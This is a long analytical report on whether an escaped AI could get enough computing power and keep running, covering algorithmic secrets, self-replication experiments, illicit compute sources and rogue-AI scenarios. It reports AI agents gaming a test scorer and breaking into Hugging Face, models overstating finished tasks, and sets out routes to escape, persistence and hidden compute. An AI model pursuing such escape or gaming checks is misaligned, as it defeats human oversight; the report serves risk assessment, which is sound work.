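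The secrets do give an advantage over developers who don't have them. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, a two-year lead would make 2,000 chips as useful as 16,000 running public methods. The escaped AI could then compete with a small AI company, but 16,000 chips is less than 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even if the secrets made each chip 100 times as effective, the AI would have the equivalent of 200,000 chips, about a third of SpaceXAI's total at that time.

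A large rival would gain far more than the escaped AI from the same leak. Methods eight times better would let a million chips do the work of 8 million, a gain of 7 million, while the escaped AI would gain the equivalent of 14,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief who lacks the compute, data or engineers to use a stolen training recipe could still sell it or pass it on. If an AI published its developer's secrets, the main effect would be to bring the other large projects closer to the leader.

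### Gains that appear only at scale

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a method saves the same proportion of compute on any number of chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small language models, removing one modern component at a time and measuring how much more compute each model then needed. The improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the design that came before the transformer. Including other papers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total factor was less than 100. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a factor of about 22,000 for roughly the same period.

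Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The larger one is the transformer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 for an easy target, 29 for a harder one and, by extrapolation, 352 at the training budgets of 2023. The other is a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, which cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. The researchers conclude that companies with large budgets gained much more from better algorithms than those with small budgets did.

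An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tested statistical models in which better algorithms also make performance rise faster with scale, and judged the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence because they ran experiments. But none of their models had more than 29 million weights, so they had to extrapolate a long way to reach the training budgets of 2023. They also acknowledge that the result is sensitive to how well they measured the LSTM.

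Even the "small" training runs in these experiments use far less compute than a small cluster could supply. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a single server of eight chips would do about 2.5 × 10^22 operations in three months, roughly twice the study's 2023 compute budget, and 2,000 chips would do about 6 × 10^24. An escaped AI could therefore benefit from nearly all the scale-dependent progress up to 2023, which is already public. It might not be able to use newer secrets that help only in runs hundreds or thousands of times larger than its own.

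Davidson gives an invented example of such a method, which saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. He argues that scale-dependence matters little for a leading company, because the company probably compares each new model with the previous year's, and the two differ only a few-fold in compute. That reasoning does not apply to a thief with a thousandth of the chips, because the difference in scale is very large.

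How much stolen algorithms are worth to an escaped AI depends on how strongly a lack of compute limits their benefit. In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two formulas. In the usual one, capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. In the other, which the paper presents as an extreme case, capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so improving the algorithms stops helping once *A* exceeds *T*. Suppose the project has *T* = 1,000, the escaped AI has *T* = 1, and both have algorithms of quality 1,000. The project's capability is then a thousand times the escaped AI's under the usual formula and a million times under the extreme one.

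The paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they were preparing for such runs. If so, someone looking for methods that suit a small cluster might find better ones. That would help an AI that could do its own research, but the secrets it stole from a leading project would still be suited to large runs.

Better data may be an exception. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models on combinations of public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They report that better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. They think the design work mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, which is of little use to anyone with few chips. They also suspect that careful data selection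 matters most for small models, which have less capacity to spare for low-quality text. So a leading project's methods for choosing data could be among the more useful secrets to steal, although whoever had them would still need to collect and filter an enormous amount of text.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Its V3 and R1 models rivalled the best American ones on several tests with roughly a tenth of the compute, partly because of better algorithms. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the most important of its innovations work best at scale. DeepSeek also had plenty of chips by the standards of an escaped AI. The often-quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and RAND cites analysts who put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

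### The recipe and the finished model

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that within a few years, algorithmic secrets would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He assumed that better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of about three each year, so the secrets would have to provide a lead of two to four years to be worth that much. He was writing about China, which has large clusters and which he thought might eventually build more than the United States. A factor of 100 could decide a race between two such rivals. But an escaped AI with a thousandth as many chips as the project would still have only a tenth of the project's effective computing power, even if the project couldn't use the same methods.

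Aschenbrenner's second argument does not depend on savings. He expected developers to run out of text to train on, after which even a much larger cluster would not produce a better model without a new approach, such as reinforcement learning. He was partly right. Mowshowitz reads the loss data as showing that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after the pretraining stage and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But the new approach did not stay secret. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Aschenbrenner had expected the gap between closed and open models to grow much wider, but it is still a matter of months.

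In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he calls hastily written, Dave Banerjee considers what a thief would gain from stealing a model's weights instead. He thinks the thief could learn the model's architecture from them but little else about how its developer made it, unless the developer had trained the model on internal documents. He doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to the model, because the original company has more chips and could undercut the thief. He thinks the most valuable thing to steal might be an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He imagines one that makes research five times as fast, which a country that had fallen behind could use immediately.

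Aschenbrenner feared the same theft more than any other, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Both have in mind a state with data centres where it can use what it steals. An escaped AI might itself be the model Banerjee describes, able to do the research but with very few chips to do it on. For anyone in that position, the weights are more useful than algorithmic secrets they lack the chips to apply.

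Secrets that improve a model after pretraining probably lose the least value on a small cluster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such methods take fairly little compute to apply and could let small teams get much more out of models that anyone can download. The gains can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released its own loss figures in December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, cautioned that they reflect nothing done after pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer takes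 substantially more compute. An AI with 2,000 chips would have fewer left for other work when it ran models that reason for longer.

An AI that escaped from a leading project would already have most of the benefit of that project's methods, because its developer would have applied them before it escaped. It could gain only from methods developed after it was. The same secrets would be more useful to someone who had an open-weight model and didn't already know them.

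## Whether AI systems can copy themselves and keep running elsewhere

An AI that took its weights out of a leading project would still have to reach a machine its developer does not control, install a working copy of itself there, and keep that copy running for weeks despite the bills and people's efforts to remove it. AI systems have reached outside machines in real incidents, and researchers have watched them install working copies of small models on poorly defended machines. No published evidence shows a frontier model copying itself, or any copied model surviving for weeks against people who were looking for it.

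The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from April 2025, measures the skills a model would need to spread. The model would have to get hold of its weights, put a copy on a new machine, obtain money or compute for it and keep access to it. The 20 families of tasks include opening a cloud account, getting weights past defences of varying strength, and making a copy that can then copy itself again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven frontier models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of them at the hardest setting. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds on average once in 14 tries would meet it if the tries are independent.

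The models were good at renting machines and handling cryptocurrency payments. They failed completely at bank-style identity checks, and they struggled to get model weights past realistic defences or set up copies that would keep running. The scores may be somewhat too low, because models sometimes claimed to have finished a task they had not begun, or noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

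The institute tested each part of replication separately and simulated outside services where it could. It argued that a model that fails some of the parts probably cannot replicate, while a model that passes them all might still fail to. *RepliBench*, the research paper, concluded that models at the time posed no credible threat. Results from the third quarter of 2025, in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, showed the same pattern: newer models were better at getting money and compute than at installing copies and keeping access to them. Experiments since then have changed the evidence on installing copies far more than the evidence on keeping them running.

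### Reaching other people's machines

The clearest evidence that AI systems can reach outside machines comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a given program to retrieve hidden text. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. It had trained the main model involved, an internal research prototype, to be persistent, and the agents rarely gave up.

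The agents were trying to get a passing score. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found. Within four hours, the agents had found a cheat that produced the right answer to any task. They then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, because they believed it would also check how they had got the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing.

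About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes pooled their work. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied private data and four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed as one. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which led nowhere, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

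All the agents' reasoning ran on OpenAI's own chips, while the outside machines carried out commands, stored files and relayed traffic. The agents used one of these machines as a base for the main attack. It belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal who had left a program open to the internet, and the agents did not breach Modal itself. Because none of the outside machines had to run a model, the incident is strong evidence that AI agents can reach outside systems but almost no evidence about whether they can install copies of themselves there.

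There is also no sign that model weights left OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents taking credentials, data and code. A copy running elsewhere would not have helped them with the test, so they had no evident reason to make one. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached some of its stored secrets, but that cluster supported the sandboxes. The evidence is still mostly the company's own account, and it would be stronger if outside investigators confirmed that no weights had left.

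A team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' internet activity at about the time they first got online without permission, on 26 May, but the decisive alert came nearly eight weeks later. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service and crashed it. OpenAI removed their access, repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI's decisive alert, on 19 July, concerned activity inside OpenAI, and the company did not connect it with Hugging Face until the next day.

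People saw parts of what was happening but did not connect them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI believes the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company was not running that kind of monitoring on these tests.

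Anthropic had a milder case in the same month. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The models mistook real systems for part of the exercise and broke into them. This case is weaker evidence of skill than the one at OpenAI because the models did not have to break out of the test environment.

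Anthropic, like OpenAI, was testing its models with fewer safeguards than its products have. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This finding is reassuring about products but much less so about escape, because those protections stay at the company when a model's weights leave.

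The agents got into Hugging Face, a real company with a working security team. AI systems have therefore already shown that they can reach defended outside machines, at least when they run in large numbers on a leading project's compute. An escaped AI on a few servers could make far fewer attempts.

### Installing a working copy

Once an AI has control of a machine, it still has to move its weights there, set up the software that runs them and start an agent that can act on its own. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments that tested these steps by giving the AI access to the target from the start. In one, Pan and colleagues (2025) had a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, copy itself, and it succeeded in 70% of attempts. In the other, Zhang and colleagues (2025), of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gave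 models access to a cluster and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. The Shanghai experiment mainly tested whether models would try, and neither experiment included defences that the models had to defeat.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the step of breaking into another server. They put an AI on one server and instructed it to take over a second and install the weights, the software to run them, the agent program and its instructions there. The second server had one weakness that was easy to exploit and no further defences. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

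| Open-weight model | Runs without a refusal | Took over the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 124 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 of 26 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 of 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 58% | 33% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. All four models were better at breaking in than at installing a copy. The largest most often failed between those two steps, when the helper agent it had launched to copy the weights could not find them. This is an ordinary mistake in systems administration, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind.

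Closed models improved quickly at the same task. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, left a working copy in 6% of runs. Six months later, Opus 4.5 did so in 16% of runs, and in February 2026, Opus 4.6 did so in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs. Both companies have since released stronger models.

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 73% of its runs, GPT-5.4 in 15% and the largest Qwen model in 7%. Those lower figures are the right measure of what a criminal could get a model to do simply by asking. The higher figures are more relevant to an AI that had escaped to pursue its own aims, because it would be unlikely to refuse to carry out its own plan.

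None of the closed models copied itself, however. Palisade could use them only through their developers' servers and had no access to their weights, so the closed models installed the largest Qwen model instead. The result with Opus 4.6 shows that a frontier model can break into a vulnerable machine and set up another developer's much smaller model there.

The Qwen copies could copy themselves again, though less reliably. Starting from a successful copy, the largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs against another server and in 6% against one further along the chain. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start and stopped it after the third copy, 2 hours and 41 minutes later.

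A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 9%, a copy needs about 11 attempts to make one successor, and at 6% it needs about 17. Failed attempts had no consequences in the laboratory, but on a monitored network each one risks detection, so a low success rate matters more there.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, let such a population grow for longer. A worm is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Theirs used a small open-weight model that fits on one GPU. They released it in an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and internet-connected devices, on which they had planted common real-world weaknesses. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm on average took control of 23 machines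 and copied itself to 20, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

Of those 20 machines, only the ones with a suitable GPU got their own copy of the weights. The others ran only the agent program and sent their questions to a machine that had a copy. A count of infected machines therefore overstates the number of independent AIs. Much of the worm's skill came from the program the researchers built around the model, which supplied technical knowledge that a model of that size lacks. An escaped frontier model would need less of this help.

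Guan and colleagues' worm can adapt, which is its main advantage over older worms. WannaCry, which spread to hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, carried a fixed set of methods, and owners could stop it by patching the flaw it used. The new worm worked out a different approach for each machine. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model was trained, by reading published warnings about them.

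In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers reported similar results with newer models in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests, which had some security steps removed (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). GLM-5.2, too, installed a much smaller model instead of itself. It had to spread this model, which has 8 billion weights, to eight machines in an isolated network, and it reached all eight in four runs out of five and seven in the other, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, *Claude团队又搞事*, 2026).

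Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could carry out many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected these models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. In their tests, a model with 9 billion weights could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Unfamiliar equipment, which used to prevent automated installation, is now a fairly minor obstacle.

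### Why a frontier model is harder to copy

The models copied in Palisade's experiments fitted on one or two data-centre chips, and those in the other experiments were no larger. A frontier model with a trillion weights needs two linked servers and is about 37 times as large as the model that was copied from Canada to India. A household computer or an ordinary company server could not run it at a useful speed, if at all. The AI would have to find data-centre hardware with enough free memory in one place, which is much rarer than poorly defended machines.

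Open-weight models are also easier to copy because anyone can download their weights. Some agents in Palisade's experiments found the Qwen weights on Hugging Face and downloaded them from there instead of copying them from the first machine. A closed model's weights can't be downloaded this way, so an escaping model would have to copy its own out of the company's guarded servers. Getting weights past realistic defences was one of the steps that models failed in RepliBench. Those results are from 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. The later experiments did not retest that step because the agents already had the weights or could download them freely.

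It would be surprising if installation itself turned out to be the obstacle.

Running a larger model takes the same kind of software spread over more chips, and Opus 4.6 could already do this for a smaller model. An escaping frontier model would lack its own weights and somewhere to put them. It could also install a smaller open-weight model as a helper, as Opus 4.6 did, but the helper would be no more capable than the models anyone can download.

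### Keeping a copy running for weeks

The threat to an AI copy on a rented machine is that the cloud company will switch the machine off if the monthly bill goes unpaid, even without knowing that the customer is an AI. At the price OpenAI paid in 2025, running one copy of the trillion-weight model on two servers, with 16 chips in total, would cost about $256,000 a year, or $21,000 a month. Running a small model on one chip would cost about $1,300 a month.

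There is little evidence on whether an AI could earn and spend such sums, and what exists is old. In RepliBench, models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but without a person's help, identity checks would have kept them from using ordinary banks. The institute expected models to do substantially better on those checks as image generation improved.

An AI that copies itself onto somebody else's machine doesn't have to pay for computing power, but the owner may find the copy. Zhou and Freeman think that a population of small models on household devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point, and that it might double within days. If it doubled every three days, it would grow by 26% a day, and defenders would have to remove about a fifth of the copies each day to stop the growth. If it doubled every week, they would have to remove about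 a tenth. That would be hard on household devices, because their owners seldom look at them, but easy in a data centre where staff can isolate every server within hours of noticing a problem.

The AI may gain little from surviving on cheap devices. According to Wallstreetcn, the Anthropic researchers set up a model with 26 billion weights by hand across fifteen television boxes that cost $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a thousand words would take about an hour. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems, and ordinary malware has persisted on such devices for years. But the malware's persistence doesn't show how much useful computing power anyone could gather this way.

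Guan and colleagues' worm ran for a week at a time, longer than the copies in Palisade's chain. But they left out anything that would help it hide, to avoid making it useful to criminals, so their experiment could not show whether such a worm would survive if people were hunting for it.

The Hugging Face incident offers some indirect evidence. After OpenAI's first clean-up, the agents got back onto the internet after only a day of renewed testing. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found material the earlier ones had left and used it to regain administrator access. Defenders who do not understand what they are removing can evidently leave enough for the next agent to use. But the agents kept coming back because OpenAI kept starting new ones on its own chips, and they stopped when OpenAI stopped the tests, whereas an escaped AI would have to supply the new agents itself.

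Even OpenAI's final shutdown took more than one attempt. By 23 July its staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down and that the weights were locked away. Six days later they found one more version still in light use and shut that down too. OpenAI does not suggest that this model had hidden itself, but does suggest that an AI that wanted to keep running might find it easier to persist in a large company's own data centre than on the open internet. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged that agents inside leading companies at that time could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

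Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first required stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication. In 2024 it was changed so that this capability prompted only further assessment, and in 2026 replication was dropped from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a category of research topics that cannot delay a release. One possible justification is that a copy without enough compute to compete may not be catastrophic. But these changes came as measured success rates for replication were rising from almost nothing to 81%, and they give the companies less reason to find out how long a copy would last.

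To find out whether a copied model could keep running, researchers would have to test one for weeks against an active security team, with real bills to pay and identity checks to pass. In 2025, the AI Security Institute named realistic end-to-end tests as a next step and warned that they would be difficult to build because real systems are complex. Until someone runs such a test with a current model, the poor persistence scores from 2025 are weak evidence that an escaped AI would soon stop running.

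## Illicit computing power: how much exists and how much could be used unnoticed

An escaped AI running on a few servers would have almost no compute compared with a leading AI project. To get much more, it would probably have to break the law or deceive somebody, because no country lets an AI own property or sign a contract in its own name. Illicit acquisition here means using chips that their owner, their seller or a government would have withheld if they had known who the user was. An AI could rent capacity under a false identity, hijack other people's machines, or obtain smuggled chips or chips diverted from an approved buyer.

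There is no good evidence on how much compute an escaped AI could get in these ways, because nobody has reported one trying. But human criminals use all of these methods, and the size of their operations gives a rough guide. If the growth rates given earlier have held, the world now has about 50 million H100-equivalents. One percent of that is 500,000, and the escaped AI's 2,000 chips in the earlier example are 0.004% of the world total.

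### What criminals manage to get

Money is the main limit on renting computing power. Renting 0.1% of the world's total would cost $800 million a year at the rate OpenAI paid in 2025, which was $16,000 a year for each H100-equivalent. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted about $1.25 billion in ransomware payments worldwide in 2023. If a single AI had collected all of that money and spent it on rent, it would have had about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.16% of today's total. It could also earn money from legitimate work, but it would be competing with every other AI offering the same work.

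The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a real incident in which a model tried to raise money and failed. Claude Mythos 5 was in one of the Anthropic tests that had a live internet connection by mistake, and it needed a phone number to open an account. It couldn't get the money for one, then completed the registration without paying. This is weak evidence about whether current models can raise money, since the model was solving a puzzle and had no reason to keep trying, but the sum was tiny compared with the rent for even one server.

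Identity checks are a less reliable limit. The models tested in RepliBench could not pass bank-style checks in 2025, but some sellers of computing power hardly check at all. In an online debate among AI safety researchers, one participant said they had rented three servers of eight H100s the week before without any identity check. Those 24 chips would be enough to run one copy of a model with a trillion weights. But they are only about one part in two million of the world's compute, so the anecdote is weak evidence that anyone could rent thousands of chips that way. Customers who want that many usually have to negotiate with a cloud company, and these companies have often already promised much of their capacity to others.

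Hijacked computers cost nothing to rent, and there are many of them. In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had dismantled 911 S5, a network of hijacked home computers linked to more than 19 million internet addresses. An ordinary home computer does very roughly 10^12 operations a second, a thousandth of what an H100 does. If each address stood for one such computer, the whole network would have had the raw speed of 19,000 H100s, or 0.04% of the world's compute. A good gaming card is at least a hundred times faster than an ordinary home computer, but most computers don't have one.

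Such a network would be far less useful to an AI than its raw speed implies. To train one model, many chips must constantly exchange results. Inside a server, an H100 can pass data to its neighbours at about 900 gigabytes a second, while a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second is 360,000 times slower. Some training methods exchange results less often, and in 2024 Prime Intellect used one to train a model of 10 billion weights on servers on three continents. However, these were data-centre servers with professional connections, and the model was small compared with those of leading projects.

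Running a finished model is less demanding than training one, but slow connections still reduce speed when the model is too large for one server. A participant in the same online debate roughly estimated that if a model with 10 trillion weights were split across 20 servers with an ordinary data-centre connection between them, the chips would run at only about 20–25% of their full speed, and slower with a worse connection. Home computers would do far worse. An AI could use them to run small models and relay traffic, roughly as researchers' experimental worms did, but they would be of little use for training a successor.

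Hijacked data-centre chips would be much more valuable but much harder to keep, because every chip has an owner or paying customer with good reason to ask why work has slowed down. An intruder that took 1% of a data centre with a million chips would have 10,000 chips, or 0.02% of world compute.

Smuggling has been the largest illicit source of advanced chips. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Those 140,000 chips would have been about 2% of the world's AI compute at the time, if each counts as one H100 and the world's stock has roughly tripled each year since.

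So people can smuggle very large numbers of chips. But the smuggling took a supply chain of people, and the buyers wanted the chips for their own use. An AI that bought smuggled chips would need somebody to install them and supply them with power. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, 140,000 chips would draw about 150 megawatts, which is more than the average use of 100,000 American homes. Some proposals for controlling AI chips borrow from the controls on nuclear material. Governments would track high-end chips, watch shipments and require chips that can report their location. These measures would make smuggling harder but would do less about the chips already sold.

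| Source | Size of the human operation | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented capacity | All ransomware payments of 2023, spent on rent | 78,000 | 0.16% |
| Hijacked machines | A network linked to 19 million home internet addresses | 19,000 | 0.04% |
| Smuggled chips | Middle estimate for China in 2024 | 140,000 | 0.3% |

These figures are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because they describe whole criminal industries or the biggest known case. Together they come to 237,000 H100-equivalents, only about half a percent of the world's compute. But that much would reduce an escaped AI's disadvantage against a project with 2 million from a thousand to one to about eight to one, or thirty to one if the project now has 7 million.

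### The debate over autonomous replication

AI safety researchers have argued for years about autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an AI earns money, pays for compute, copies itself and adjusts when people try to stop it. In the online debate already mentioned, one side defended the fairly modest claim that rogue AIs of about human ability would be hard to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. Many chips are privately owned, and no authority keeps a list of them. If the United States and its allies clamped down, other countries might keep looser rules to attract business. Rogue AIs could also work in many separate groups, and governments have seldom eliminated every member of an insurgency or a hacker network.

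The same side conceded that it did not expect rogue AIs to obtain even 5% of the world's GPUs, and it thought their position would get worse as companies and governments took more care over who received the newest chips. It also did not claim that replication alone would let an AI take over or do significant damage, which would probably take much greater abilities or many more resources.

The opposing side replied that an AI gains power by doing more, which also makes it easier to find. It accepted that internet crimes are hard to prevent. But stolen money is useful to an AI mainly for buying compute, and the opposing side thought those payments would be relatively easy to block. A third participant doubted that, because blocking them would mean controlling the great many people who buy or rent a server with eight H100s.

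A large population of rogue AIs will not stay secret, because every additional copy is another one that investigators could trace. Suppose they have a 1% chance each month of tracing each copy, independently of the rest. The chance that all copies stay hidden for a month is then 85% with 16 copies (0.99^16), 37% with 100, and practically zero with 1,000. But tracing one copy removes the others only if it leads investigators to them, so a population can become public knowledge long before anyone can get rid of it.

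On this reading, the two sides are mostly addressing different questions. One is talking about removing rogue AIs completely and the other about limiting their growth, and governments could quite possibly limit growth without achieving complete removal. The 5% figure is also a smaller concession than it seems, because 5% of today's compute is 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and would cost $40 billion a year to rent. An AI with a twentieth of that, or 0.25% of today's compute, would have 125,000 H100-equivalents, far more than a small cluster. The important question is whether rogue AIs could reach a few tenths of a percent, and neither side gave a number for that.

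### Hiding, improving and gathering resources

Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, gives a reason to think an escaped AI would grow slowly. In *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, he argues that it has to hide from people and other AIs, improve itself to gain an advantage over its competitors, and gather money, allies, compute and robots. These tasks interfere with each other. Large training runs and gathering resources both make the AI easier to notice, and gathering resources also takes effort away from self-improvement. If the AI only hides, it gains no advantage over its competitors.

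The AI could do the tasks one at a time, staying hidden at first and growing later. Turchin accepts this but thinks it would still take longer than it would for an AI with unlimited compute. The delay matters because other AI projects keep advancing. He compares a rogue AI to an AI start-up that must also conceal its owners and its final goals.

A commenter replied that it is not difficult to carry out large training runs in secret. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, two well-funded American start-ups, had published no details of their training runs. Turchin called this a good point but answered that data-centre providers presumably know who their customers are.

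The start-ups are a weaker example than the commenter suggests. Outsiders may not know what the start-ups are training, but their existence, founders and investors are public knowledge, and their cloud companies know how many chips they use. An escaped AI would need to hide its identity, which ordinary commercial secrecy does not do. But Turchin's answer depends on how carefully a cloud company checks a customer who pays on time. If the AI operated through a real business with human directors, the cloud company might know the business well without knowing that an AI was giving the orders.

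Larger customers probably attract closer scrutiny. A customer with 2,000 chips spends about $32 million a year and uses a little over 2 megawatts of power, too little to stand out in a large cloud company's accounts. A customer with 100,000 chips spends $1.6 billion a year and uses about 110 megawatts. Few organisations buy that much, and those that do attract attention from senior staff, bankers and journalists. So Turchin's conflict seems mild for an AI that stays on a small cluster, but severe at about the size where the AI would start to catch up. It is also milder for an AI that can improve without large training runs.

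### What the scenarios assume

Any story or forecast about an escaped AI depends on an assumption, stated or not, about where the AI gets its compute. The best-known story is *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, published in March 2022. Its AI, Clippy, raises money through a cryptocurrency scheme, easily gets past identity checks and uses a single software flaw to take over a billion devices. It then uses those devices to train itself into a far more capable successor. When governments try to shut down the internet, the shutdown mainly stops law-abiding companies and causes an immediate recession, while many separate networks keep running.

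A billion ordinary computers would have the raw speed of about a million H100-equivalents. If the world's AI compute has tripled every year since the story appeared, the total in early 2022 was only about 250,000 H100-equivalents, and Clippy would have had four times that. Today a million is about 2% of the total. The devices in the story are supposed to be reasonably powerful, and if they were ten times as fast as an ordinary computer, they would still amount to about a fifth of today's total. But the growth of data centres has weakened the story's main assumption each year, and the slow links between home devices were always a problem for it. Gwern deals with the slow links by giving Clippy a highly efficient way to train across many machines at once, but nobody has shown that training can work on anything like that scale over home connections.

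*AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* takes compute more seriously. It is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly capable models. In the alternative version, rogue AIs begin to spread in mid-2026, after a developer publishes the weights of a capable enough model. Many people deliberately release copies and give them some starting money. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027, after OpenBrain's Agent-2 has leaked. In a comment, the scenario's author put the ceiling at a few million instances, because Agent-2 is too large for more to run.

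How much compute that means depends on how many agents share a chip. Across the earlier range of 1 to 40 agents per H100-equivalent, the estimate varies by a factor of 40.

| Stage of the scenario | Rogue instances | Compute with one agent per H100-equivalent | Compute with 40 agents per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 100,000 | 0.2% of the world's | 0.005% |
| Early 2027 | 1 million | 2% | 0.05% |
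| Ceiling, taking "a few million" as 3 million | 3 million | 6% | 0.15% |

The author's reason for the ceiling suggests that each chip would run closer to one instance of Agent-2 than to 40. If so, renting chips for a million instances would cost about $16 billion a year, which is what OpenAI spent on cloud compute in 2025. Rogue AIs seem unlikely to earn that much within a year of first appearing, with governments hunting them and other AIs offering to do the same work. They could more plausibly earn enough to run cheaper models, which would cost $400 million, about a third of what ransomware gangs earned in 2023.

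Even at the high end, no single AI in the scenario controls a million chips. About 70% of the instances in November are trying to make money, mostly for the people who released them, and 20% do cyberwarfare for states. Only 3% have destructive goals. If that share held in early 2027, that would be about 30,000 instances, not all with the same goal. These instances attack power grids and water plants, but most of the attacks fail. The rogue AIs have too little compute to train better models, so they can only fine-tune themselves and improve the programs around them. Agent-2, a model built by somebody else, replaces most of them when it leaks.

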